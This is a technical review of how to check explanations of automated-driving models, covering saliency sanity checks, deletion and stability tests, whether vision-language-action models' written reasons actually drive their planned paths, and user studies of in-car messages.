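Gagvani and colleagues warn that mistakes by the image editor can confuse the results. An editor that removes the bag may also smooth the road surface or leave a shadow, and the planner may be reacting to that instead. A simulator avoids this problem. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used the CARLA simulator to make traffic images that are identical except for a single concept, because no such collection existed. The comparison is cleaner, but the images look less like the roads the taxi drives on, so an assessor could reasonably ask for both edited and simulated images.

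Driving world models are networks that generate video of how a scene might continue. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists several that are described as counterfactual, including a Waymo demonstration that replays a recorded drive along a different route. These show what might have happened if the car had acted differently. They can help someone judge whether braking was wise, but they don't explain why the planner chose to brake.

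### Simpler stand-in models

To build a surrogate, the company runs its planner on many scenes, records each decision, and trains a readable model, such as a short decision tree, to predict those decisions from facts about the scene. Of all these methods, a surrogate comes closest to answering the authority's question about when the taxi does something. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe how Ponn and colleagues trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to predict a camera-based detector's performance from information about the surroundings. A forest is hard to read, so they used Shapley values to see which conditions mattered.

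Other surrogates, such as LIME, cover only one scene. LIME makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for those copies. One common version of SHAP is based on LIME, so Shapley-value methods and surrogates overlap.

Rudin's objection, that the reader can't tell where the imitation goes wrong, applies to all these methods. Companies can also make an imitation look better than it is by reporting only how often it agrees with the original model. If a driverless taxi brakes hard in 100 out of 10,000 scenes, an imitation that never brakes hard agrees with it 99 per cent of the time but explains nothing about its hard braking. An assessor should therefore also ask what share of the taxi's hard stops the imitation predicts, and what share of the hard stops it predicts actually happen.

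### What researchers have neglected

The review by Kuznietsov and colleagues is the best guide to where in a vehicle these methods have been applied. In September 2023 they searched three databases for work on explaining automated driving that was motivated by safety or trust, and selected 84 publications.

Most of this research deals with cameras and planning. The reviewers found much less on control, on laser scanners (LiDAR), and on systems that merge data from several sensors. This is a serious gap for buyers, because a heat map of the camera image may be irrelevant if the laser scanner made the vehicle stop. The reviewers found many methods for end-to-end systems, but these were mainly attention maps, heat maps and similar by-products. Few papers tested explanations on people, and the evaluation of heat maps and attention maps was usually superficial.

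The reviewers conclude that post-hoc analyses based on Shapley values, attention or saliency are "neither consistent nor necessarily correct", and are not enough on their own for regulators or courts. They are especially concerned about attention-based explanations, which can look plausible but be wrong.

Their search is now three years old, and some newer work is more demanding. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains planners that use six cameras, and tests each highlighted region both by keeping it and by deleting it. But Gagvani and colleagues still used a single front camera, and say they have not explored planners with several cameras or LiDAR.

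### First check: randomise the weights

A buyer or assessor can run three checks on a heat map before relying on it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the first. The company makes the map for its trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and makes the map again. The randomized network has learned nothing, so its map should look very different.

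When the method fails, both maps trace the outlines of the bag, the kerb and the parked cars. The method is then acting as an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines in any picture without a trained network. Such a map looks convincing because outlines usually belong to objects, and readers think of their own reasons why those objects would matter.

Adebayo and colleagues found this in widely used methods. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, hardly changed as the researchers randomised the network layer by layer. With integrated gradients, a bird was still visible in the map after they had randomised many layers, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the answer had become unrelated to the original. Assessors should therefore compare the numbers behind the maps, including their signs, instead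 of judging the maps by eye.

Similarity scores also need careful interpretation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with three detectors and four methods on 15 images. With the Faster R-CNN detector, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern after randomisation, which raised a standard measure of similarity between the maps. On the paper's own scale, all four methods scored 7 with the newest detector, but the two versions of guided backpropagation scored only 1 with Faster R-CNN. The result depended more on the detector than on the method, so a supplier can't rely on a method having passed the test with someone else's network.

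The test result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially built images containing more than one object, and guided backpropagation passed. The assessor should choose scenes from the taxi's ODD, preferably with several objects.

A pass shows only that the map depends on what the network has learned. It doesn't show that the highlighted object caused the braking.

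### Second check: delete what the map highlights

Deletion tests that directly. Yang and colleagues measure it in two ways. Let *P* be the planner, *x* the full set of images and *R* the highlighted region:

necessity = ‖ *P*(*x* without *R*) − *P*(*x*) ‖

sufficiency = −‖ *P*(only *R*) − *P*(*x*) ‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two planned paths. Necessity should be large, because removing the region should change the plan. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because the region alone should produce nearly the same plan. Yang and colleagues use both measures because either can mislead on its own. Keeping only a piece of redundant background may happen to preserve the plan, and removing almost anything may disturb it.

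An invented result for the taxi shows what to look for. The figures are the planned braking in metres per second squared.

| Image given to the planner | Good map | Bad map |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Highlighted region filled in | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| Region of equal size elsewhere filled in | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Everything except the highlighted region filled in | 5.4 | 0.2 |

The bad map might highlight a parked car beside the bag. Filling in the car lowers the braking by only 0.2, barely more than the 0.1 from filling in a random piece of pavement, so the car wasn't the main reason. Masking Kim and Canny's spurious blobs also had little effect on the model's output.

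The third row also shows a second kind of failure, in which the planner reacts strongly to any filled-in region because of the filling itself. A black rectangle in the road may look like an obstacle or be unlike anything in the network's training data. Testers should repeat the test with a realistic edit that restores the road surface. Manalu and colleagues do something similar for vision-language-action models by removing the object that a model gives as its reason and running the model again. A decision may have two sufficient reasons, as the lane change did, so testers should also remove objects in combination before they reject a map.

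### Third check: compare neighbouring frames

A camera recording 20 frames a second on a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h takes a picture every 56 centimetres. The scene hardly changes between frames, so the explanation should hardly change either, as long as the plan stays the same.

Suppose the taxi plans to brake at about 6 m/s² in ten consecutive frames. A stable map keeps highlighting the bag as it drifts across the picture, while an unstable one jumps from the bag to a lamp post, the sky, and back. A company that shows only the third frame could have picked it because it looked right, so the assessor should choose the sequence and ask for every frame.

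A jump in the map may reflect a real change in the planner, which can start to rely on something else while still outputting a brake command. Testers can check for this by running the deletion test on the frames before and after the jump. With SHAP, they should also repeat the calculation on a single frame, because the values vary slightly with the random sample of groups. If the two largest contributions swap places between runs, the company needs a bigger sample.

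Stability alone is little evidence that an explanation reflects the model. An edge detector would outline the bag steadily in all ten frames without using the model, and only the first check would detect this.

### Debugging and screening

These methods are most useful to people who can test the explanations they produce. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists finding bias and errors in a trained model as a main advantage of post-hoc explanations. An engineer can tolerate some wrong leads because she checks each one before changing the software. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025), for instance, compares saliency maps to examine how adapting a steering model to Australian roads changed which parts of the image it relied on.

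Motzkus and Bernhard found faults that driving scores alone would not have revealed. When they removed the rear camera's images from a planner called iPad, the internal features they were monitoring didn't change, so the camera apparently contributed nothing. In another planner, GTRS, a feature that responded to a car ahead also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Cars ahead often stop at red lights, so the network had probably learned to treat a car ahead as a sign of a red light. An engineer would want to test GTRS at a red light with no car in front.

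Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder to find such features. This is an extra network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then label each feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most. Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three suspicious features in GTRS, without retraining it, and reran the benchmark.

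| Benchmark score (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Adding the autoencoder had already lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the net gain was smaller than it appears in the table. The car also made less progress, which would matter to a taxi company. Still, the explanation led to a specific change, and the researchers could measure its benefits and drawbacks.

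The labels on such features are only rough guides. Gagvani and colleagues took features that responded when they added a stop sign, a red light or a pedestrian, and increased each feature's activation by hand. The braking changed in the expected direction 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Screening means using explanations to decide which scenes deserve a closer look. Yang and colleagues suspected that a planner is more likely to err when it depends on a small part of what its cameras show. They calculated how concentrated each explanation was within and across the six camera views, and used this to predict whether the planned path would hit something in the recorded scene. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions averaged 0.77 across three planners and did about as well on scenes they had held back. Predictions based on simple facts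 about the scene, such as the number of visible objects, scored between 0.55 and 0.64. When they produced the explanations with an older method, the average fell to 0.67.

A score of 0.77 could mean, for example, that the indicator catches 70 per cent of the bad plans and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the good ones. If 100 out of 10,000 recorded scenes contain a bad plan, engineers would have to look at 3,040 scenes instead of all 10,000, and they would miss 30 of the bad plans. If the same indicator were used as an alarm in a moving taxi, about 98 per cent of its alarms would be false.

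## Checking a driving model's stated reasons

Some driving models explain their actions in written sentences, which people can read without having to interpret a heat map. These explanations can be clear but false, so a company that shows one to a passenger or an investigator still has to establish that the stated reason was connected to how the model drove.

### From commentary to reasoning

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained one network to drive and a second to explain the driving in a sentence. They distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the driving network's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its output afterwards.

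Their driving network gave attention weights to different parts of each image. In one introspective version, the explaining network received the same weighted parts. In another, it calculated its own weights, and training penalised any difference between the two sets:

penalty = *λ* Σ *αᵢ* (log *αᵢ* − log *βᵢ*)

Here *αᵢ* is the driving network's weight for part *i* of the image, *βᵢ* is the explaining network's weight, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the weights match. The rationalising version had no penalty. In one clip, the driving network gave weight to the car in front. The introspective versions wrote that this car was moving slowly, while the rationalising version wrote that the car was turning right.

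Kim and colleagues built the BDD-X dataset, with 6,984 videos and more than 77 hours of human driving, to train their system to give explanations. Online workers imagined that they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver did and why. The researchers acknowledge that even these human-written explanations are rationalisations, because the workers weren't the drivers.

Human judges then rated explanations of 250 clips. They accepted 66.0 per cent from the version with the penalty, 64.0 per cent from the rationalising version and 62.4 per cent from the version with shared weights. The best and worst differ by only nine clips. The judges rated whether a sentence fitted the video, and a rationalisation can fit just as well, so reading an explanation is a poor way to tell whether it is a rationalisation.

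Wayve, a London company that develops driving software, asked its drivers to describe what they were doing and why as they drove. It used this commentary for LINGO-1, a 2023 model that described driving and answered questions about it. LINGO-2, from 2024, produced both the words and the driving. The drivers' commentary is better evidence of their reasons than an onlooker's guess, but it doesn't show why a network drives as it does.

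Most VLAs of 2025 and 2026 write text before they plan. Alpamayo writes a single sentence, and AutoVLA writes a longer chain of reasoning. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, but Manalu and colleagues point out that its planner receives a set of numbers from the language model instead of the text.

### Reasons written in hindsight

A VLA learns to write reasons from examples, and *Alpamayo-R1* criticises the examples in earlier datasets. Some are vague ("the ego vehicle should be cautious"). Others mention things that don't affect the decision, such as sunny weather, or give a cause that appears only later in the video. Nvidia's labelling rules address each problem:

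- Annotators choose from a fixed list of seven speed decisions and eight steering decisions.
- In most scenes where the car reacts to something, they label the moment half a second before it reacts.
- They may name only causes that were visible in the two seconds before that moment.
- They prefer the immediate cause. If the car stops behind another car at a red light, the reason is the other car.

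The model first learns to imitate these labelled examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for giving reasons that a larger model rates highly, for driving in a way that matches its stated reasons, and for choosing a good path. Nvidia reports that this second stage improved the reasoning score by 45 per cent and consistency by 37 per cent.

The labels still start from something the car is known to have done. If a driver slowed down to read a street name while a pedestrian was standing on the pavement, an annotator will be tempted to write that the car slowed for the pedestrian. Nvidia's rules let annotators mark a cause as unobserved, but to do so they have to recognise that the real cause is missing.

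In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how hindsight affects the labels a large AI model writes. They took 100 scenes with hard braking, stops or sharp turns, and had the same model explain each scene twice, using prompts that were identical except that one included the path the car had taken. Two people rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them. They found severe hallucinations in 50 per cent of the explanations written with the path and 29 per cent of those written without it. In one case, the model invented a mandatory-turn sign to justify a turn.

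A rate of 29 per cent is still high for text that other models will learn from, but hiding the path clearly helped, so Huang and colleagues built a training method around it. The model first sees only the scene and the route, and commits to a decision such as "slow down and go straight". It then sees several possible paths and picks the one that matches. The model gets zero reward for a wrong choice. For a correct choice, the reward is the share of a weighted checklist, prepared for that scene, that its reasoning satisfies.

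Presenting the scene before the paths made a large difference even without training. A general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, picked the right path 28.1 per cent of the time when given the scene and the paths together, and 56.6 per cent when given the scene first. Training raised this to 77.9 per cent. A score for the quality of the reasoning rose from 0.43 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues call it a causal-faithfulness score, but it measures whether the text fits the scene and makes sense, not whether the text determined the choice.

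Hiding the paths prevents the model from working backwards from an answer while it writes. It doesn't force the model to use what it wrote, because the images are still available when it picks a path. A tester could check this by replacing the written decision before the model picks. If the model still picks the same path, the decision wasn't guiding it.

### Better driving without faithful reasons

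Companies can argue for written reasoning on practical grounds, since it can improve the driving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "functional" if it does this, and treat whether it is faithful as a separate question.

Evidence is mixed on whether a driving model's stated reasoning affects its plan. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) stopped Alpamayo-R1 from writing its reasoning sentence, and the average distance between its planned path and the recorded one rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained other models and found that removing the reasoning hardly changed their planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them a lot. It proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

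Even if a model clearly plans better after writing out its reasons, that wouldn't settle whether the reasons are faithful. Writing a sentence gives the network more steps of computation before it plans, which could help whatever the sentence says. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also describes designs in which the text and the path come from the same visual features but the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text, so the text can only explain the action after the fact.

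### Changing the reason

The most direct test keeps the images fixed and edits the sentence. Manalu and colleagues did this with four VLAs. A model might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect = *d*(edited reason) − *d*(paraphrased reason)

Here *d* is the average distance between matching points on the new path and the original one. The cameras were also blanked for comparison. The table gives results in metres for the three models tested, all on the same 349 driving events.

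| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision to a different one | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depends more on whether there is a proper text than on which decision the text contains. For Alpamayo-1.5, the decision matters more, but even the largest effect of changing the text is about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

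The two models rank in the opposite order on the test of stated directions. AutoVLA's path usually ended on the side its text named, while Alpamayo-1.5's did so slightly less than half the time. So AutoVLA's reasons usually agree with its driving but have little influence on it, while Alpamayo-1.5's have more influence but often disagree with the driving. An authority that tested only for agreement or only for influence could easily assume that a model had both.

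The distances show how far a path moved but not whether it moved as the new sentence required. A car that brakes a little harder after reading "nudge left" still adds to the total. Averages may also hide scenes where the new sentence had no effect. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, and its path didn't change.

A tester could replace the taxi's sentence "Stop for the pedestrian entering the lane" with "The lane is clear, so keep going". If the taxi still stops, the original sentence wasn't necessary for the stop. That may be good for safety, because a planner that also uses the images may still detect and brake for a pedestrian the text omits. But the text can then give only part of the reason for what the taxi does, so a company that cites the images as protection against a wrong sentence can't also claim that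 the sentence fully explains the driving.

### Changing the picture

Testers can also edit the scene and have the model write a new reason. Manalu and colleagues removed the object that a model had named, along with its shadow and reflections, in 425 cases across three models. None of the new reasons implied that the object was still there, which suggests that the models weren't simply repeating stock phrases. But the path didn't always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while the path stayed almost the same.

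Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who both work for Nvidia, ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 scenes, then repeated each scene with eight kinds of damage to the images: four strengths of random noise, two of fog, one that made the images too dark and one that made them too bright. The model's written reason changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons, or about a third.

| | Reason unchanged | Reason changed |
|---|---|---|
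| Comparisons | 10,525 | 5,443 |
| Mean deviation of the path | 4.1 m | 21.8 m |

Despite the ratio of 5.3, the deviations are smaller on the road than they sound, because the paper's formula combines the differences at all 64 points of the path into one number. Dividing by √64, which is 8, gives a typical difference of about 0.5 metres per point when the reason stayed the same and 2.7 metres when it changed. The paper's 5-metre threshold for an unsafe deviation corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point, which is too small to support the paper's remark that such deviations are enough to carry a car across several lanes.

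Part of the gap may also be due to chance. The model uses random numbers to generate both the text and the path. The researchers reset the random seed before every run, but if both steps draw on the same sequence, a longer or shorter sentence would change the random numbers used for the path. Repeating each scene with several seeds would show how much this matters.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest treating a change in the model's stated reason as an alarm. In their data, this would have caught 65 per cent of the deviations above the threshold, with false alarms in 10 per cent of the other cases. The alarm needs a clean image for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have. They propose comparing neighbouring frames instead, but haven't tested this. Problems couldn't be detected from the wording alone, because the model wrote that the lane ahead was clear just as confidently when the image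 was damaged.

The result may be useful as an alarm, but it doesn't show that the stated reason controls the path. Fog could disturb visual features that both the reason and the path depend on, causing them to change together. Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves call the link correlational.

A model should also recognise which parts of a scene matter. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions to test whether models can distinguish active causes, such as the green light that lets a car proceed, from dormant ones, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and from irrelevant objects, such as a parked car. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent correctly, while guessing would score 45.8 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, although some of its errors may be formatting problems, because answers that the software couldn't read counted as wrong.

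Across the 13 models, the correlation between these scores and errors in the planned path was only −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and +0.5. The safer conclusion is that a supplier can't use a model's good answers about driving as evidence that it drives well.

### Five links from scene to path

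Foutter and colleagues break the reasoning into steps that testers can check separately. Their model writes a description of the scene and a justification, picks a manoeuvre from a fixed list, and then produces a path. A critic called Pinocchio checks five links between these steps. The table shows how each link could fail for the taxi, and how often the links held on about 20,000 scenes from German roads. One version of the model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only accurate paths, and the other also received rewards from Pinocchio.

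| Link | Possible failure | Path reward only | With Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene to description | The text describes a pedestrian, but the object is a bag | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description to justification | The text describes an empty road, then yields to a pedestrian | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification to manoeuvre | The text yields to a pedestrian, then selects "keep speed" | 95.5% | 97.3% |
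| Manoeuvre to path | The text selects "yield", but the path doesn't slow down | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification to path | The text calls for slowing gently, but the path is an emergency stop | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | | 43.4% | 61.4% |

To build the critic, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label each link as consistent or inconsistent, then trained a smaller model to reproduce the labels. Four people checked 100 traces, and Gemini agreed with their majority on 87 to 95 per cent of the labels for each link. The training reward is roughly

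reward = −(path error) + Σ log *c*

where *c* is the critic's estimated probability that a link is consistent. A link with *c* = 0.9 costs 0.1 points and one with *c* = 0.1 costs 2.3, so glaring contradictions cost the most. The added reward made the planned paths slightly worse, with an average error of 4.32 metres instead of 4.17.

Gemini also judged the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect the model learning to match Gemini's judgments, including the wrong ones. A panel of people who had no part in labelling would be a better judge.

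Foutter and colleagues also edited dangers such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in about five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with about three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of about two scenes could easily be chance. All the models failed in more than nine scenes out of ten, though none had seen AI-edited images in training.

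### Agreement and cause

Training a driving model to keep its stated reasons consistent with its path may not make those reasons causal. The same increase in reward can come from the path changing to follow the reason, or from the reason changing to fit a path the model would have chosen anyway.

A pedestrian might happen to be standing at the kerb where the taxi brakes out of habit. The taxi's text would then describe her, give caution as the justification and select "yield", and the planned path would slow the taxi down. All five links would hold, even though the taxi would have braked without her. Foutter and colleagues accept this limit, calling consistency necessary but not sufficient for a causal reason. Their stricter definition requires the path to turn right if somebody overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", whatever the images had suggested.

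According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 have the same architecture, but only Alpamayo-1.5 went through reinforcement learning. Its path shifted much more when it was given a decision from another scene (0.48 metres, against 0.07 for Alpamayo-R1), so this training may have given the text more influence. Yet its path ended on the stated side in 46 per cent of scenes, against 49 per cent for Alpamayo-R1. This is only one pair of models, but the results don't support the idea that the text's influence on the path and its agreement with the path improve together.

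Other training methods try more directly to make the stated reasons influence the actions. *ARC* (2026) trained robots on reasons that spell out the effect each action should have, and found that the part of the model producing the actions gave more attention to the text. High attention doesn't prove influence, as the driving networks with spurious highlights showed. Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward based on swapping reasons during training. All five links then held in 43.9 per cent of the German scenes, almost the same as with the path reward alone.

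A company that trains its model for consistency should therefore repeat the editing tests on the finished model. The consistency score is still useful for finding false or contradictory text, but the company shouldn't present it as evidence that the text determined how the model drove.

### Delay, computing and deployed cars

A driving model takes time to write a reason. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's tests on a data-centre processor, Alpamayo-R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per scene, during which the taxi would travel 89 to 167 metres at 40 km/h. The model's path covers only the next 6.4 seconds, so it would be out of date before the model had finished producing it. Nvidia, however, reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in its own road tests, or 1.1 metres at the same speed. With suitable hardware and software, a model can evidently produce a short reason fast enough, but results from a slow research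 set-up may not apply to the version in the car.

How developers check a driving model's stated reasons affects how much extra computing training requires. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, using a checklist prepared in advance made each training step 0.5 per cent longer, while using a judge that examined the images during training made it about 70 per cent longer.

Developers can also save time by having the model write less. Some models reason in words only when a scene seems to need it, so an investigator might find no text for a stop that the software treated as routine. Others learn from written reasons but reason in internal numbers when they drive. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that such a model may keep the driving improvements from this training without preserving any faithfulness the written reasoning had.

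It is often unclear whether cars in service produce written reasons at all. Nvidia presented its Alpamayo models, released in January 2026, as teacher models that developers could use to train smaller ones, not as software to run in the car. Waymo lists written rationales among the outputs of one of its models, but this doesn't establish that its taxis produce them on the road or that the planner uses them.

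An authority that receives a written reason for the taxi's stop should first ask which model wrote it and when. If the driving model wrote it before planning the path, the company can run the editing tests on that model and log the text with a timestamp. If another model wrote it afterwards from the video, the company should label it a rationalisation.

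## Testing whether explanations help people

A stated reason can pass every editing test and still be useless to the person who hears it. To find out, testers have to watch people use it, and decide beforehand what counts as help. An explanation could help someone in a car in at least four ways:

- She predicts more accurately what the car will do next.
- She takes over in time when she has to.
- She relies on the car when it is working well, and not otherwise.
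- She feels at ease.

A message can do well on one of these and badly on another. "Everything is under control" might calm the taxi's passenger after the stop for the plastic bag, but it wouldn't help her predict the next stop. She can't intervene, so comfort may be a good enough reason to show her a message, provided it is true. But comfort is harmful if it makes a driver who has to supervise the car slower to brake. The CW-Net studies measured prediction, but many other studies measure only how people say they feel.

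### Trust that matches the car

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the car in control. Trust calibration means matching how much people rely on a system to how reliable it is. A driver relies too much on a Level 2 car if she reads her phone while it heads for a closed lane, and too little if she brakes at every junction it handles well.

In an invented test, drivers supervise a car that handles most scenes but fails in some. Each group hears a different message.

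| Message | Trust rating (out of 7) | Take over when the car is about to fail | Take over when the car is fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.0 | 60% | 20% |
| A | 6.2 | 40% | 5% |
| B | 4.8 | 75% | 15% |

A company that measured only trust would choose message A, even though drivers who see it miss 60 per cent of the failures. Message B lowers trust slightly, but drivers who see it are better at telling failures from normal driving. Higher trust can be an improvement if people trusted a reliable car too little to begin with, but a trust rating alone doesn't show whether they did.

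Researchers do not always distinguish higher trust from calibrated trust. *VLM driven risk adaptive HUD interactions for trust calibration* (2026) reports that one version of a windscreen display produced higher trust, higher perceived safety and lower mental effort than another. To show calibration, trust would also have to fall when the car became less reliable. Ratings of trust may not even reflect behaviour. In a driving simulator, Petkac, Sato and colleagues found that subjective and objective measures of trust did not agree (*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*).

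There is some evidence that both information and training can help people calibrate their trust in autonomous vehicles. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which an animated heartbeat showing the car's uncertainty helped people calibrate their trust. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a review by Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), describes a study in which trained drivers reacted faster in emergencies and calibrated their trust better than untrained drivers. An authority should therefore ask whether an hour of training would help drivers more than a new display.

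### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

The best-known experiment on drivers is by Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?* They put 64 students in a simulator at Stanford University. The students steered along a 12-kilometre route, and the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris and jaywalkers. One group of 16 heard no message. The others heard a voice announce the braking in one of three ways:

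- "Car is braking" (how the car was acting)
- "Obstacle ahead" (why it was acting)
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" (both)

Students who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead" drove best, with an average of 1.06 times, but they also disliked their message most and felt anxious. Students preferred "Obstacle ahead" on its own. A company that chose its message by asking drivers would not have picked the one that led to the best driving.

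Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they neglected the steering. That is plausible, but the evidence for any difference in safety is weak. The researchers compared six measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only road-edge excursions differed significantly. The reported statistic implies a probability of about 0.011 that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Multiplying by six, a common correction for testing six measures, gives about 0.065, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Giving the reason also made no difference for students who weren't told how the car was acting, so the experiment doesn't show that "Obstacle ahead" is safer than silence.

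### Faster or smoother takeovers

Other simulator studies look at drivers who have to take back control. In *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations* (2023), spoken explanations generally led to the best takeovers, followed by messages on the instrument panel, while coloured ambient light had little or no effect. This is consistent with how little time drivers have to read at speed, since they can listen while watching the road.

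The newer results are less encouraging. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) tested 64 people in a Level 3 simulator and found that takeover times were not significantly shorter with an explanatory display than with a basic one.

Reaction speed alone may also be the wrong measure. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) tested alerts that drivers could see, feel or both. With the combined alert, a plain signal produced the fastest reactions and the most abrupt manoeuvres. Adding information about the surroundings slowed the first reaction but led to the gentlest manoeuvres. An extra half-second is worthwhile if the driver has ten seconds to take over, but may cause a crash if she has two. The paper therefore recommends simple alerts when time is short and more informative ones when it isn't.

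How much explanations help can also depend on what has gone wrong. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues studied drivers of Level 3 automated cars during attacks designed to fool the driving software. In their preliminary results, explanations helped with some attacks more than others. A company that tests its explanations on only one type of failure could easily pick one where they work.

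### Vague messages and wrong ones

An accurate display of what a car perceives will sometimes reveal mistakes, and Omeiza and colleagues studied how passengers react to them. They gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator, with a voice explaining the driving. On one ride the messages were vague, calling pedestrians "road users" and traffic lights "traffic signs". On the other two they were specific, so passengers could hear any mistake in the car's perception. The mistakes never affected the driving, and passengers couldn't take control. Afterwards, they rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

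| Messages | Wrong messages | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Any errors hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, mostly right | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, half wrong | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People were significantly more anxious on the half-wrong ride than on either of the others. They pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe 4.9 times on average, compared with 2.3 on the vague ride and 1.6 on the mostly right one. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the difference from the mostly right ride was only 0.04 points and wasn't significant.

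It is less clear whether specific messages made people want to take over. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) compared the vague ride with the mostly right one and reported that specific messages did have this effect. Its numbers match those in the 2024 paper, which suggests that both used the same 39 people, so it shouldn't count as a second study. The 2024 paper analyses all three rides together and reports a significant difference only between the vague ride and the half-wrong one.

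The extra anxiety may have been reasonable, even though it looks like a drawback of transparency. A passenger who hears that a green light is "switched off" cannot know that the mistake is harmless. Vague messages would have kept her calm by hiding evidence of a fault, which she would be right to report in a real taxi.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, went further by making some explanations wrong on purpose. They showed 232 people simulated driving videos and analysed 24 scenes, in which the car always drove correctly. Each person saw each of their scenes with three different messages. For example, if the car braked for a pedestrian, the messages could be that it was braking for a pedestrian, braking for a cyclist, or merging right because of a cyclist.

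| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People thought worse of the driving when the explanation was wrong, even though the driving was identical. Errors in the explanation that would have caused a crash if the car had acted on them also lowered confidence more than other wrong descriptions of what the car was doing. Adding poor explanations to a car that drives well may therefore make passengers less willing to use it.

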